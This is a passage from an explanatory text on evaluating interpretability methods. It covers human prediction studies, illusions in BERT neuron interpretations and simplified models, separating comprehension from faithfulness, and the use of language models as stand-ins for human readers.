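- The prototype method shows the most similar case from a set the model has learned.
- The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the output changes.
- The composite combines all four.

The table shows the change in the students' accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of question.

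| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records and prototypes on altered inputs. With 20 comparisons in the table and a 5 percent threshold, one would be significant on average even if no explanation had any effect. Most estimates were also uncertain by 8 to 11 points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a useful method.

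For new inputs, practice may also have affected the results. The students studied 16 examples, made predictions, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but a second look at the examples might have helped without them. A comparison group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much the second look helped.

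The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students made better predictions with explanations they rated higher. The composite was one of the two highest-rated explanations for both networks, but it did not clearly improve the students' accuracy for either.

An explanation can seem clear and still be of no use, as one question shows. The network had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this rating. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule applied only when "bittersweet" was present, so it gave the students no information about the altered review, which the network rated as negative.

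Some students struggled to remember what they had learned because they could not look back at the 16 examples while making predictions. A test like this measures memory as well as understanding. If readers would normally have the explanation in front of them, they should also have it during the test.

More recent results are mixed. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 455 online participants saliency heatmaps for an image classifier and asked whether the classifier was right. Participants were correct 51.4 percent of the time, but their average confidence was 73 percent. They gave one of the two answers more often, choosing it in 70 percent of the cases where it was right and 67 percent of those where it was wrong. The study had no group without heatmaps, but with accuracy this close to guessing, the heatmaps are unlikely to have helped much.

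For language models, the form of the explanation seems to matter. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares two kinds of explanation that a model can write about its own answer: a list of the most important words and an account of its reasoning. According to Poché and colleagues, accounts of reasoning are substantially more useful for predicting a model's answers to altered questions.

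*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It examines models' explanations of their own mistakes and unusual behaviour, with five other language models making the predictions instead of people. Ordinary explanations helped none of the five predictors. After the explaining models were trained to do this better, they made specific, confident claims about what would have changed their behaviour. These claims were often wrong, and they helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones.

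A model that answers a reader's questions directly could also worsen the illusion of explanatory depth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know things they can easily look up or get from an AI.

### Clear explanations that are false

A reader can also understand an explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the model if the explanation is false. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron changed from one collection of texts to another.

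In a collection of questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as a wartime air battle. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each pattern was easy to see, but anyone who had looked at only one collection would have misunderstood the neuron.

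Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that produced the highest activations in BERT or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and 14 percent of the random sets. But they also found one in 82 percent of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, so a recognisable pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a special meaning. Across four collections of text, the neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

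This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together in its activation space, and each collection fills its own region. So the sentences farthest in any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a town may all date from the 1930s, but north does not mean "built in the 1930s", and the northernmost houses in the next town may be new.

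An ordinary prediction test might not catch this mistake. Someone who believed neuron 221 responds to questions about songs could do well on new questions from the same collection. The test also needs cases from other sources, such as passages from novels for this neuron or postcards from another country for the digit classifier. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise recommend checking any interpretation on several datasets.

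*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), by Friedman and colleagues, warns that a simplified model used to explain a whole network can match it on familiar data but diverge from it on new data.

Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever 2*a* + 3*b* is above zero, where *a* and *b* are two numbers in its activations. In the familiar data, *a* is always 1 or −1, and *b* stays between −0.1 and 0.1. Nearly all the variance is in *a*, so someone using PCA might keep *a* and drop *b*. The rule "yes if *a* is positive" then matches the network every time on this data, because 3*b* is never large enough to change the sign of the total. But if a new input has *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, the total is −1, so the network answers "no" when the rule predicts "yes".

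A researcher cannot tell from a reader's score alone whether mistakes come from the reader or the explanation. To find out, the researcher can have a program apply the explanation exactly, then compare the program's answers with the network's and the reader's.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the explanation gives the network's output | 95 | 75 |
| Cases in which the reader applies the explanation correctly | 75 | 95 |
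| Cases in which the reader predicts the network's output | 70 | 70 |

The last row assumes that the reader and the explanation are never wrong on the same case, because two mistakes on a two-way question would give the right answer. Reader A needs a clearer explanation or more practice. Reader B already understands almost all of the explanation but would get only 75 right even with perfect understanding, so Reader B needs a more faithful explanation.

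Comprehension and faithfulness therefore need separate tests. The faithfulness test in this example compares only outputs, so if an explanation describes steps inside the network, researchers also have to change the activations and check whether the effects match the description. Readers can also predict well with the wrong theory, as some participants in the feed-ranking experiment did.

### Can a language model take the test?

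Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use programs as stand-ins. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a program on the same information a participant would see, then test it on new cases. They tried this on three tasks: predicting a model's output, predicting whether raising one input would raise the output, and detecting errors in the training data. When one kind of explanation helped the programs significantly more than another, it also helped people significantly more.

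Chen and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. Their programs lack human biases and learn from explanations differently from people. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) train a stand-in with the same architecture as the model it predicts. Explanations that linked phrases in one text to phrases in another helped it most. People might also find such links useful, but they don't share the stand-in's architecture or training.

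A large language model can stand in for a human reader without special training, since it can read the explanation and make predictions. However, Poché and colleagues warn that it may bypass the explanation and work out the likely answer from the question itself. Comparing its predictions with and without the explanation helps, but a strong model may do so well without it that there is little room to improve. *Would this change your answer?* shows that the same explanation can help one model and mislead another. The choice of model can therefore determine the result, and human readers may not resemble any of the models.

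Language models also lack the memory limits that make many explanations hard for people. A model can look back at all 16 of Hase and Bansal's examples at any time, and can easily handle a list of 37 concepts. A test that used models in place of people would therefore tend to favour longer explanations if they contained more information. In the extreme case, a program given the digit classifier's 13,002 parameters and the formula could predict every output, so the list of parameters would score higher than any explanation a person could use.

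Models that stand in for human readers are more useful for rejecting explanations than for approving them. If a capable model that does not tire cannot predict anything better after reading an explanation, the explanation probably contains little that would help a person either. There are exceptions, such as a picture in which people recognise a shape that the model misses. An explanation that passes still needs to be tested with people. Hong and Roth used both human participants and language models to evaluate how useful a model's explanations are for predicting its behaviour.

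When a model stands in for a human reader, researchers could also try to give it a human-like memory, for example by taking the explanation away after one reading and letting the model keep only a short note. They would then have to check whether the model struggles with the same explanations as people do and makes the same mistakes.
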